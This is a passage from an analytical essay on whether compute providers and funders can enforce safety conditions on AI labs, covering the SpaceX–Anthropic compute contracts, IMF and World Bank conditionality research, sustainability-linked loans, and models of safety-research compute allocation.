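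It is unclear whether the contract contains any such clause. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the formal announcement did not include one. The post did not define harm or say who would judge it, and Willison presumed that Musk would decide. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of surviving two years. His doubt was more about Musk, who "can change his mind", than about the wording of any provision.

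The companies' filings do give SpaceX a way out, and it has nothing to do with harm. When SpaceX published its own stock market prospectus in May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either party could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The two companies changed the terms later in the year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the versions side by side:

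| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total through 2029 | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

From January, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to withdraw capacity without proving that anyone has been harmed, so a "harm humanity" clause would add little except speed. But 90 days is a long time to wait if a model is dangerous, and Anthropic could keep using the chips throughout. Before January, the clause matters a great deal, because without it SpaceX is bound by its promise to keep supplying Anthropic, whatever Anthropic's models do.

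Anthropic's updated prospectus of November 10 kept the $120.5 billion ceiling and the 2029 end date, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported on November 23 that Musk thought Anthropic might seek another ten gigawatts.

### What a cut-off would cost SpaceX

The best evidence that SpaceX could carry out a threat without serious harm to its business is a letter from its lawyers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's staff had asked on May 29 whether SpaceX should file its Anthropic agreements publicly. A company must file an ordinary business contract if its business depends substantially on that contract. SpaceX answered on June 1 that it did not depend on Anthropic. It said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers"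 because advanced computing capacity was so scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side could leave the agreements without a contractual penalty.

SpaceX had a reason to make redeployment sound easy, since saying otherwise might have forced it to publish the contracts. But it did have other buyers. Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

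Using the chips for Grok looks harder. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips. An outside customer that rented the whole site might not have this problem. According to Roytburg, Grok also had too few users to use the site's full capacity.

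The letter is also about a smaller deal. In June SpaceX had to consider replacing a customer that paid $1.25 billion a month. At $3.1 billion, replacing it would take more than three new customers of Google's size, or about twenty of Reflection's. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies.

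The cost to SpaceX of cutting Anthropic off would depend on how quickly it found new tenants and how much they paid. If all of Anthropic's capacity sat unused for two months, SpaceX would forgo $6.2 billion, nearly all of it profit, because it has already paid for the buildings and chips. If it then rented out the capacity for 20 percent more than Anthropic paid, it would recover that loss in ten months. If it could get only half of Anthropic's price, it would keep losing $1.55 billion a month. The 90-day notice period helps SpaceX by giving it time to look for tenants.

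### What scarcity does

A shortage of compute therefore increases the lab's loss from a cut-off, because it has nowhere else to go, and reduces the provider's loss, because other customers are waiting. In the invented example, suppose that a waiting customer would take over the capacity and reduce the backer's lost revenue from $400 million to $40 million. If the backer owns no shares in the lab, withholding now leaves it $110 million better off, so the lab believes the threat and runs the tests.

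Svensson wanted aid donors to make countries compete for one pot of money, so that a donor would lose little by refusing one of them. A chip shortage creates roughly the same competition among labs without the provider having to arrange it. This makes SpaceX's threat to withhold compute from Anthropic much more believable than the World Bank's threat to withhold aid from Kenya. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so it might gain from the lab's trouble, whereas the World Bank did not want Kenya to fail.

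But a provider in this position can threaten a lab over anything, not only safety. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could use the notice clause to cancel the agreements and offer new ones at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause is also a risk for SpaceX, whose revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At the October rate, a doubled price would cost Anthropic an extra $3.1 billion a month.

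Musk had already given another reason to end the lease. In late May he wrote that the short term was SpaceX's idea and that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute got "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

A safety condition is weaker when the provider might cut off a lab for other reasons, because a lab gains from complying only if compliance makes it more likely to keep its supply. Suppose the required tests cost a lab $200 million and losing its compute would cost it $1 billion. The lab sees a 40 percent chance of losing its compute if it skips the tests and a 30 percent chance if it runs them, because the provider may want the chips back anyway. Running the tests reduces the lab's expected loss by $100 million, which is less than they cost, so the lab skips them even though it takes the threat of a cut-off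 seriously.

A lab thus has to believe both that the provider will cut it off if it breaches and that the provider will keep supplying it if it doesn't. Musk offered Anthropic some reassurance when he promised it a "reasonable off-ramp" in May and said in July that he would not sabotage the company, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). The non-cancelable periods in the October terms are a firmer assurance than either statement, but they also prevent SpaceX from giving notice over safety, unless an unpublished clause allows it. A contract that neither side could cancel except for a stated safety breach would provide both the assurance and the threat.

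### Fixed contracts, shares and other suppliers

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that of all the compute deals Anthropic names, only the SpaceX agreements let either party leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers and owes much of it regardless of how much compute it uses. A provider that has sold capacity for a fixed term would normally breach its contract by stopping early, and might have to pay damages as well as lose revenue. It could threaten to cut off a lab over safety only if the contract let it stop over a safety breach.

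Scarcity makes a threat to withhold more believable, but less so when the backer owns shares in the lab. In the example with a customer waiting, a backer that would also lose $150 million on its shares ends up $40 million worse off by withholding, so it doesn't withhold. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, so they would lose roughly $28 billion for every $100 billion that a cut-off took off its market value. SpaceX is not known to own a large stake. The chip company AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts and is also buying up to $5 billion of its shares, so if Anthropic left SpaceX for AMD, it would replace a fairly independent supplier with one more reluctant to cut it off.

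SpaceX's threat to withhold compute is likely to be strongest in the first months of 2027, when it can give notice and Anthropic has few replacements ready. SpaceX could withdraw by the end of May. The first gigawatt of AMD capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027, and about 400 megawatts from the data center company TeraWulf should follow late that year. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027.

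After that the threat may fade quickly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it plans to replace the short-term compute with multi-year capacity. Cape Fear Advisors assume that it would end the SpaceX agreements first. A lab has little to fear from losing chips it was about to give up. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027, Musk said that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September and hopes to add about ten more in 2027. If it and its rivals build on that scale, the shortage that gives SpaceX its bargaining power could ease.

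A backer can also make its threat more believable by threatening a smaller penalty. Broadcom's penalty interest is one example. SpaceX has two separate agreements with Anthropic and could give notice on only one, which would put less of its own revenue at risk than ending both. A provider could go further and write escalating penalties into the contract, such as a higher price after one skipped test and the loss of a tenth of the chips after a second. The lab would have less to lose than from a full cut-off, but more reason to believe that the provider would carry out the threat.

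## What a condition asks for, and whether meeting it changes anything

A lab can take a threat seriously and still do only what the condition's wording requires. Whether it complies depends partly on how much the condition requires, and complying may change very little. The IMF's own evaluators have studied both problems in loans to governments. Banks and bond investors have had the same problems with private companies since they began tying interest rates to environmental targets.

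### Shallow and deep conditions

*Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, covers structural conditions, which mostly require reforms rather than numerical targets. The office works separately from the IMF's lending staff. It had data on 7,139 structural conditions from 216 programs that the IMF approved for 94 countries between 1995 and 2004, an average of 17 conditions per program per year.

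The evaluators looked more closely at 43 of the programs and graded 1,306 conditions by depth, meaning how much lasting change each would bring about if the government carried it out.

| Depth | Example | Share of conditions | Met on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Submit a draft law on financial disclosure to parliament (Moldova) | 43% | 53% |
| Limited | Audit the civil service (Côte d'Ivoire) | 53% | 56% |
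| High | Privatize the Uganda Development Bank | 4% | 32% |

The compliance rates leave out prior actions, which governments meet almost by definition. Overall, governments met 54 percent of the remaining conditions on time. This overstates compliance because the data exclude programs that collapsed, and including them would bring the rate below half. Compliance with the IMF's numerical targets was above 80 percent.

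Deep conditions did worst, which makes sense because selling a state bank takes more than a minister's approval. More surprisingly, governments met only about half of the conditions that required little more than a plan or a draft. One explanation is that the officials who agreed to a condition often weren't the ones who had to carry it out. The IMF negotiates mainly with finance ministries and central banks. Compliance was 64 percent for conditions on taxes, which those officials control, but 29 percent for conditions on privatization. It was also lower in programs that covered more sectors, though not in programs that simply had more conditions. Similarly, a lab's finance chief could agree to a condition that security engineers and product managers then have to carry out.

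The evaluators next checked whether reform continued in the same sector after a government had met a condition. It continued in about 55 percent of sectors, stalled in almost 40 percent and went backward in the rest. These figures were almost the same whether the government had met the condition on time, met it late or in part, or missed it.

This test was crude because it counted any later reform in the sector, even one unrelated to the condition. It could have hidden a modest effect, but a strong one should still have shown up. Deeper conditions were no better at keeping reform going, and reversals were more common than average in the sectors that had them. The evaluators thought this might be because the IMF asked for deep reforms where governments were least willing to make them.

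They also studied 13 countries in detail and judged progress satisfactory or moderate in six. Programs tended to be more successful when the government wanted the reforms and the plan tied each condition to a particular problem and put the steps in order.

The evaluators recommended dropping conditions with little depth and limiting the rest to perhaps four or five a year. The IMF's Board rejected a cap as too rigid, but in 2009 the IMF stopped using performance criteria for structural reforms and relied on benchmarks and prior actions instead. Kincaid's 2018 update of the evaluation, also titled *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, found that the average number of conditions per completed review fell from 9.3 in 2003–07 to 6.2 in 2010–17. The number per program each year did not change, because reviews became more frequent. On-time compliance rose from 52 to 57 percent.

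Kincaid did not grade the new conditions for depth or retest whether compliance led to reform. An IMF staff review covering 2006–10 had found more deep benchmarks than before, but almost half of all benchmarks still had little depth. The small rise in compliance is therefore weak evidence that the conditions achieved more.

### Loans with environmental targets

A sustainability-linked loan is the closest commercial parallel to a safety condition on AI funding. The company can spend the money on anything, but its interest rate depends on how it performs against environmental, social or governance (ESG) targets. As with a safety condition, a private backer asks for something that mainly benefits people outside the deal, so the bank may lose nothing if the company pollutes more. Both sides can also gain a better reputation from the condition, even if it changes nothing.

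The rate changes are small. In 2019 the packaging company Crown Holdings took out a loan whose rate moves by 2.5 basis points, or 0.025 percentage points, when its sustainability rating changes by one notch. On $1 billion, that would change the interest by $250,000 a year. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a credit line for the computer maker HP, whose rate would rise by 12.5 basis points if its credit rating fell one notch. For riskier European borrowers in 2022, the total adjustment was usually between 7.5 and 10 basis points in either direction, according to Reorg (2023).

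These loans do well on two of the three terms in the formula for when a lab complies. If the target is a published rating, the bank can easily see a miss, and the contract changes the interest rate without anyone having to decide to punish the borrower. But the loss (L) is so small that avoiding it would hardly cover the cost of new equipment, let alone a new business model.

Kim and colleagues studied 1,831 sustainability-linked loans from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. The borrowers tended to have better ESG scores than other companies before they got the loans, and their scores did not improve afterward. For 37 percent of the loans, the researchers could find no public information on a measurable target or how it affected the rate. Companies with these opaque loans had worse ESG scores after getting them. They were also less likely to draw on their credit lines, and a rate change does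 not affect a company that draws nothing.

Including fees, the loans cost borrowers up to 18 basis points more than similar ordinary loans. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies with transparent loans were paying a bank to certify what they were already doing, while the others were paying to look green.

Other research mostly points the same way. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023) scored the quality of the targets in loans from 2017 to 2022 and found that only some gave borrowers a credible incentive. They also found no significant improvement in ESG performance. But Kim and colleagues cite research on European companies whose performance did improve.

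Borrowers can also have a good record for reasons unrelated to their loan conditions. Du, Harford and Shin (2026), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, found that companies with these loans defaulted less than similar companies without them, but mostly because banks had picked safer companies to begin with. They studied credit risk rather than pollution, but the same could happen in AI if careful labs were the most willing to accept safety conditions. Labs with conditions would then have fewer accidents than labs without them, even if the conditions did nothing.

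Du and colleagues also found that banks that made these loans attracted deposits in the early years but lost them later, as suspicion of greenwashing grew. A backer that wants credit for imposing a condition may have little reason to make it strict, at least until the public becomes suspicious.

### Bonds that missed their targets

Sustainability-linked bonds usually have a larger penalty. The interest rate rises by a standard 25 basis points when the issuer misses its target, and ABN AMRO found no clear rationale for that figure. Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025) reported that more than 250 bonds faced deadlines in 2025, up from about 24 the year before. The car-rental company Europcar and the electrical manufacturer Legrand were among the issuers that had recently missed targets.

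GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that early misses, including one by the Greek utility Public Power Corp, are welcome because they disprove the belief that the targets are always easy. That is fair, but the misses also show that the penalty wasn't enough to make those companies meet their targets.

ABN AMRO cites research that issuers often save more from the better price investors give these bonds than they would pay for missing a target. Suppose a company sells a seven-year, $500 million bond and saves 10 basis points a year, or $3.5 million over the life of the bond. If it misses its target and pays 25 basis points more for the last two years, the penalty is $2.5 million, which leaves it $1 million ahead. How common this is remains disputed. GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* reports that, according to bankers, the bonds rarely get a better price than the issuer's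 normal debt. It also reports complaints that issuers can avoid a penalty by repaying the bond early or changing how they measure the target.

The penalty also goes to the investors, who earn more when the company fails to meet the condition. Many responsible investors have avoided the bonds for this reason, IPE reports. An AI backer that charged a higher interest rate after a safety breach would also profit from the breach. It could avoid this by requiring the lab to pay the penalty into a fund for safety research.

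European companies issued €0.52 billion of the bonds in the first quarter of 2026, almost 90 percent less than a year earlier, according to AFME (2026), a trade body for European banks.

Green loans may have worked better than sustainability-linked loans. They have no performance target, but the borrower may spend the money only on environmental projects. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) compared both kinds with ordinary loans made from 2018 to 2022. Borrowers' emissions did not change significantly in any of the three years after the 196 sustainability-linked loans. After green loans, emissions were much lower by the second and third years. There were only 30 green loans, though, and companies already planning to cut emissions may have been more likely to take them.

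De Novellis and colleagues also looked at borrowers with the 44 sustainability-linked loans that had clear, measurable environmental targets. These borrowers later had better environmental ratings than borrowers with vaguer targets, but they did not cut emissions significantly more. A backer that relies on a safety rating for labs could likewise see scores rise while the danger stays the same.

### Four conditions for a lab

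The shallowest of four possible AI conditions would require a lab to publish a safety framework, which states the dangerous abilities the lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A backer could easily check whether the lab had published the framework by the deadline. But the lab could comply without constraining itself much, by setting thresholds that no model is likely to reach, promising only to "consider" safeguards, or rewriting the document when a new model comes close to a limit. In the IMF evaluators' terms, publishing a framework is like submitting a draft law. The condition would be deeper if it also required the lab to follow the framework and get the backer's consent before weakening it.

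Outside testing before release requires more of a lab. A government institute or specialist company would try to get the new model to do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A missing test report would be obvious, but a lab might be able to weaken the testing without anyone noticing. It could give the testers only three days, or an early version of the model, or choose a company that depends on its fees. It could also call a new model an update, or use the model internally for months before releasing it.

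Even a thorough test may change nothing if the contract sets no consequences for a bad result. A condition that requires only a test report resembles the civil-service audit in Côte d'Ivoire, which the evaluators graded as having limited depth. A deeper condition would bar the lab from releasing the model until the testers confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

A third condition could set a security standard for the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. An auditor could check who is able to copy the files and hire hackers to try to steal them. These checks would make a breach of the standard fairly clear, but an actual theft might go unnoticed because the original files stay where they are. The lab could appear to comply by securing one data center while leaving copies in another unprotected,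 or by tightening access for the audit and granting exceptions the following week. A standard that applied to every copy at all times would be deep, but it would slow down researchers who use the weights every day. If labs behave like governments, they will meet such a standard less often than a requirement to publish a framework.

The fourth condition would reserve a minimum share of the lab's compute for safety research. To define failure, the parties would first have to agree on which compute the share applies to. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, for example, covered only the compute it had secured by then. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as safety research, which is harder.

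### Telling safety research from capability research

An experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may stop it from doing something its user never wanted, and it also makes a better product. A lab could therefore meet a minimum share of compute for safety research by relabeling work it was already doing. Suppose a lab uses 100,000 chips for research, 6,000 of them for safety, and a condition requires 10,000. If the lab reclassifies 4,000 chips' worth of work on following instructions as safety research, it complies without changing any experiments.

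Labs don't yet keep accounts that would show whether meeting a safety condition changes anything. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but it based the figure on best-effort labels for one week. The company runs its compute as one pool and plans its use in total rather than by task. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

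Accurate labels would not be enough, because real safety research can also speed up capability research. Gan, an economist, studies this with a model of a lab that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The lab starts with 5 percent of its compute in safety research and an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to about 15 percent by taking compute from customers cuts that chance to about 58 percent. These probabilities depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so comparisons between cases are more informative.

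Gan then asks how well a regulator would do by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests this under 13 different assumptions about that research. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points above what an informed regulator could achieve with a similar rule. When safety work does advance capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points in one of the main cases. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose less from a safety share than expected, and an informed regulator would have demanded a larger one. In that case, learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would close the gap, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

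A backer that sets a minimum share would therefore need to know what the research leads to as well as how many chips it uses. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors to assess the controls. But Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

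### When cheaper compute makes labs less safe

A backer could also reward a cautious lab with cheaper compute, but this may not be safe, because the lab's rivals may react to it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that compete to develop a powerful technology. Each lab buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which hurts every lab.

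Two equations describe what a lab gets for its compute:

performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

Here P and S are the amounts of compute the lab puts into performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more compute. θ is the strength of the trade-off, and the higher it is, the harder it is to make a powerful model safe. The safety figure gives the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, so a figure of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

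Suppose cheaper compute leads a lab to use four times as much for both safety work and performance. Safety is then multiplied by 4^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, safety rises by a factor of about 1.41, and an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster becomes 85 percent. If θ is 1.5, safety falls to about 0.71 of its former level, and the chance drops to 74 percent, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety work lowers it.

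In the full model, labs also choose how to split their compute, and each responds to the others. Jensen and colleagues solved it by computer and found the same threshold for identical labs: cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. A backer therefore can't infer that a lab has become safer just because it spends more on safety.

The results are less intuitive when only one lab gets a discount. In one version of the model, two labs are alike except that the cautious one expects to lose twice as much from a disaster, and the backer halves the price of compute for one of them. If the cautious lab gets the discount, it can improve its AI's performance and perhaps its safety. Its rival is then less likely to win, so the rival moves compute from safety to performance to keep up. Because either lab can cause a disaster, the rival's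 cut to safety may outweigh any safety improvement at the cautious lab.

Suppose the cautious lab's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 95 to 97 percent, while its rival's falls from 90 to 80 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from about 86 to 78 percent. These numbers are invented, but Jensen and colleagues describe this mechanism. They found that giving the discount to the less cautious lab is often better. Its lead lets it spend more on safety, and the cautious lab is less willing to cut corners to catch up.

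The result depends on what makes a lab cautious and on who can cause a disaster. If caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, then helping the cautious lab is better as long as the labs' beliefs differ enough. If that lab is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals, the discount often reduces safety. In the model, a very large discount for a single lab makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favored lab can concentrate on safety. This assumes that labs value performance only as a way to beat their rivals.

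Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of values rather than proving them. In their model, labs make their choices once and cannot drop out of the race, so the model is more useful for identifying a danger than for predicting its size. The discounts in the model also come without conditions, and the researchers suggest studying contracts in which a lab commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute.

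Such a contract could reduce the pressure on rivals. If the cautious lab could use the cheap compute only for safety research, much as a green loan pays only for environmental projects, its performance would improve less and its rival would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But the lab could then move its own compute from safety to performance. To prevent this, the backer would also have to require the lab to keep funding its existing safety research. That again depends on being able to tell safety research from other work.

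## Ownership: whether the lab already wants what is asked

A lab that wants to do more safety research has no reason to relabel other work as safety research to meet a quota. Loopholes matter mainly when the lab would rather not do what the condition requires. Many researchers who study lending to governments think ownership, the b in the formula for when a lab complies, affects compliance more than anything the lender does.

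In 2001 the IMF defined ownership as "a willing assumption of responsibility for an agreed program of policies" by the officials who have to carry it out. By this definition, a finance minister who signs only to get the loan does not have ownership of the program.

### What predicted success

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, tested the idea on World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995. They had political data for 220 reform programs and almost complete data on the Bank's work for 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its management, had rated each program a success or a failure. It judged whether reform had happened, so a government could not earn a good rating by meeting trivial conditions.

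Dollar and Svensson described each country's politics with four facts: whether voters had elected the government, how long its leader had been in power, how many government crises occurred during the program, and how ethnically divided the country was. In the smaller sample, 117 programs succeeded and 65 failed.

| | Successful programs | Failed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 50% | 32% |
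| Average number of government crises | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff-weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |

In their statistical model, a newly elected government that began a reform had about a 95 percent chance of success, other things being equal. An authoritarian leader who had already ruled for 13 years had about a 65 percent chance. The four political facts together predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly, only a modest improvement on the 64 percent or so that someone would get right by always predicting success. The model also uses the number of crises, which is unknown until the program is under way.

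The Bank spent almost 50 percent more time supervising the failures than the successes. Staff were probably rushing to rescue loans already in trouble, though the supervision itself might have done harm. To separate the two explanations, Dollar and Svensson used differences in staff time that came from a country's region, income and population. These factors affected how much attention a loan got but had no visible direct effect on whether the reform succeeded. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision made any difference. The number of conditions and the size of the loan were not clearly related to success either. Dollar and Svensson concluded that donors cannot create reformers, so they should look for them.

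Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues (2003), in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, reached a similar conclusion about the IMF. They measured implementation by whether a program was interrupted, how far the government complied with its conditions, and what share of the promised money the IMF paid out. Programs did worse in countries with strong special interests, unstable or divided politics, or an inefficient bureaucracy. Neither the IMF's own effort nor the number and type of conditions made a material difference.

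Dollar and Svensson acknowledge that they could not compare reform with and without conditions, because every program in their data came with a loan. The World Bank also rarely withheld the money. Zambia received four of these loans in the 1980s, worth $212 million, and the Bank cancelled less than 2 percent of the money even though its evaluators rated three of the four programs as failures. The study is therefore good evidence that more conditions and more supervision achieve little when the lender pays anyway, but weak evidence about conditions that a lender enforces.

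Parts of a government can also disagree about whether they want a reform. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Main Findings and Recommendations*, from its 2007 evaluation, governments needed a strong economic team that owned the program to carry out its conditions. For the reforms to last, the ministries and agencies implementing a condition apparently needed to want it too.

### The objection that conditions add nothing

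A government that wants a reform will presumably carry it out without a condition, and the evidence suggests that a condition will probably fail if the government doesn't want the reform. In *Conditionality and Ownership in IMF Lending*, Drazen (2002) asks why a program in a country's own interest would need conditions, and finds the IMF's answers evasive. In his view, a condition makes sense only if interests conflict.

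The formula for when a lab complies partly resolves this. In the earlier invented example, testing costs a lab $200 million and the expected penalty for skipping it is $100 million. A lab that values testing at more than $200 million will test without being asked, and one that values it at less than $100 million will skip the tests despite the condition. The condition changes behavior only at labs that value testing at between $100 million and $200 million. Such a lab partly wants to test, so conditions do work best on willing recipients, but the lab would not have tested without the condition. If the backer raises the expected penalty to $150 million, the condition also works on labs that value testing at as little as $50 million.

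Ownership can also become a circular explanation. Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, notes that the IMF often blames failed programs on a lack of "political will" but defines the term poorly. If the only sign of political will is that the program succeeded, the explanation can never be proved wrong.

He adds that willingness can make a treatment look better than it is. Patients who are determined to get well may see a doctor more often and also recover faster, whatever the doctor does. Sustainability-linked loans raise the same problem, because banks gave them to companies that were already safer.

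### Why a willing recipient might accept a condition

One reason is that people change their minds once they have the money. A government may sincerely plan to invest a loan but prefer to spend it once the money arrives. Drazen describes models in which conditions bind a government to its original plan, which makes lenders willing to lend it more. Conditions can also bind a government's successors. Before the IMF lent to South Korea in December 1997, it asked the main candidates in that month's presidential election to endorse the program. A lab's founders might accept a testing condition because they worry about what their successors would do, or what they themselves would do if a rival pulled ahead.

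Conditions can also help one faction against another. In Drazen's main model, a government wants a reform but an interest group can veto it. Suppose importers would lose 20 units from a devaluation, which they can block, and would gain 30 from an IMF loan. If the loan comes without conditions, they block the devaluation and gain 30 instead of 10. If the loan depends on the devaluation, they get nothing by blocking it and 10 by accepting it, so they accept. The government therefore needs the condition to get a devaluation it already wanted.

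This works only if the opponents benefit enough from the loan. If the loan were worth just 15 units to the importers, they would block the devaluation either way. Drazen shows that a condition can still help when the opponents don't benefit from the loan, provided they have enough power to shape the policy themselves. The opponents then know that the government has a reason to reject any weak compromise that would lose it the loan.

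Vreeland argues that some governments join IMF programs for the conditions alone. *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* uses data on 199 countries from 1952 to 2000 to identify the program country that least needed a loan, Uruguay in 1990. Uruguay's president wanted economic reforms that others could block, and an IMF agreement gave them more to lose if they did. Voters still repealed key parts of his privatization law in a 1992 referendum. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that members of some countries' economic teams had asked for particular conditions to help win policy arguments at home.

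Accepting a condition can also show outsiders that a recipient is serious. Suppose a strict testing condition would cost a careful lab $20 million, because it already does most of the tests, and a careless lab $200 million. If customers would give $100 million of extra business to any lab that accepted the condition, only the careful lab would accept it, and customers could tell the two apart. But if the backer never enforced the condition, the careless lab could accept it, skip the tests and still get the extra business. Dollar and Svensson make this criticism of World Bank loans. More than a third of the programs failed and the Bank paid most of the money anyway, so investors could learn little about a government's intentions from the fact that it had a loan.

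All these arguments depend on enforcement. A promise does not bind a later leader if breaking it has no consequences, and a reformer cannot persuade colleagues with a threat they don't believe.

### Measuring ownership before the result is known

A researcher has to measure ownership separately from success to avoid circular reasoning. *Government Ownership of IFI Conditionality Programs*, by Konstantinidis and Reinsberg, defines ownership by what a government would have done without the condition. Ownership is high if the program requires roughly what the government would have done anyway.

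Nobody can observe what would have happened, so they estimate it from other countries. For each country with conditions on trade and foreign investment, they build a weighted average of countries whose IMF programs had no such conditions. They choose the weights so that the average resembles the real country before its program began, mainly in how open its economic rules already were. They then compare the two over the next four years:

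ownership = −|actual openness − estimated openness| ÷ estimated openness

A score of zero means that the government did exactly what it would have done anyway. If a country's estimate was 60 on the openness index and it reached 66, its score would be −0.10, meaning it went 10 percent beyond its own preferences.

Governments with lower ownership scores renegotiated their programs more often and received more waivers. The estimated chance of returning to the IMF within five years of the program's end was about 30 percent for governments with perfect scores and 75 percent for those with the lowest. These are simple correlations from about twenty programs, so they could have other causes.

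The measure also gives a perfect ownership score to a government that ignores its conditions, because that government does what it would have done anyway. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg therefore exclude interrupted programs. As a result, the measure is useful for studying how reluctantly a government complied, but not for predicting whether it will comply.

Their main case, Indonesia, seems to count against the view that conditions work only on governments that already want the reforms. President Suharto signed a revised agreement with the IMF in 1998 and immediately told parliament that he was not committed to it. Dollar and Svensson's model also predicted that a reform program under Suharto was unlikely to succeed, because he was an authoritarian leader who had ruled an ethnically diverse country for more than 30 years. Yet Indonesia opened its trade and investment rules much further than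 it was estimated it would have on its own. However, Suharto resigned that May, and his successors may have been more willing to reform.

In a later version, *Government Ownership of IMF Conditionality Programs*, Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2024) point out that a condition may be a binding promise, a signal or expert advice. An observer who doesn't know which it is can't tell from the condition alone whether the government wanted the reform.

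There are too few AI labs to build a convincing average of labs similar to a given one. Before signing, a backer could instead record facts that don't depend on how the condition turns out, such as how much the lab spent on the safety measure in the past year, whether it kept the measure up when a release was late, and whether the people who control release dates and computing capacity support it.

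### DeepMind's ethics board

In one early case, an AI lab set the safety conditions and its buyer had to meet them. When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board to oversee how the technology was used. They also reportedly got Google to promise not to use their work for military purposes.

Google never published the board's membership. According to later accounts, a group of outside advisers met at SpaceX in 2015, and little came of it. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

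The founders wanted the board, but Google was the one that had to give up some control, so its b in the formula was low. After the sale, the founders could threaten little except to leave, so Google faced a small L.

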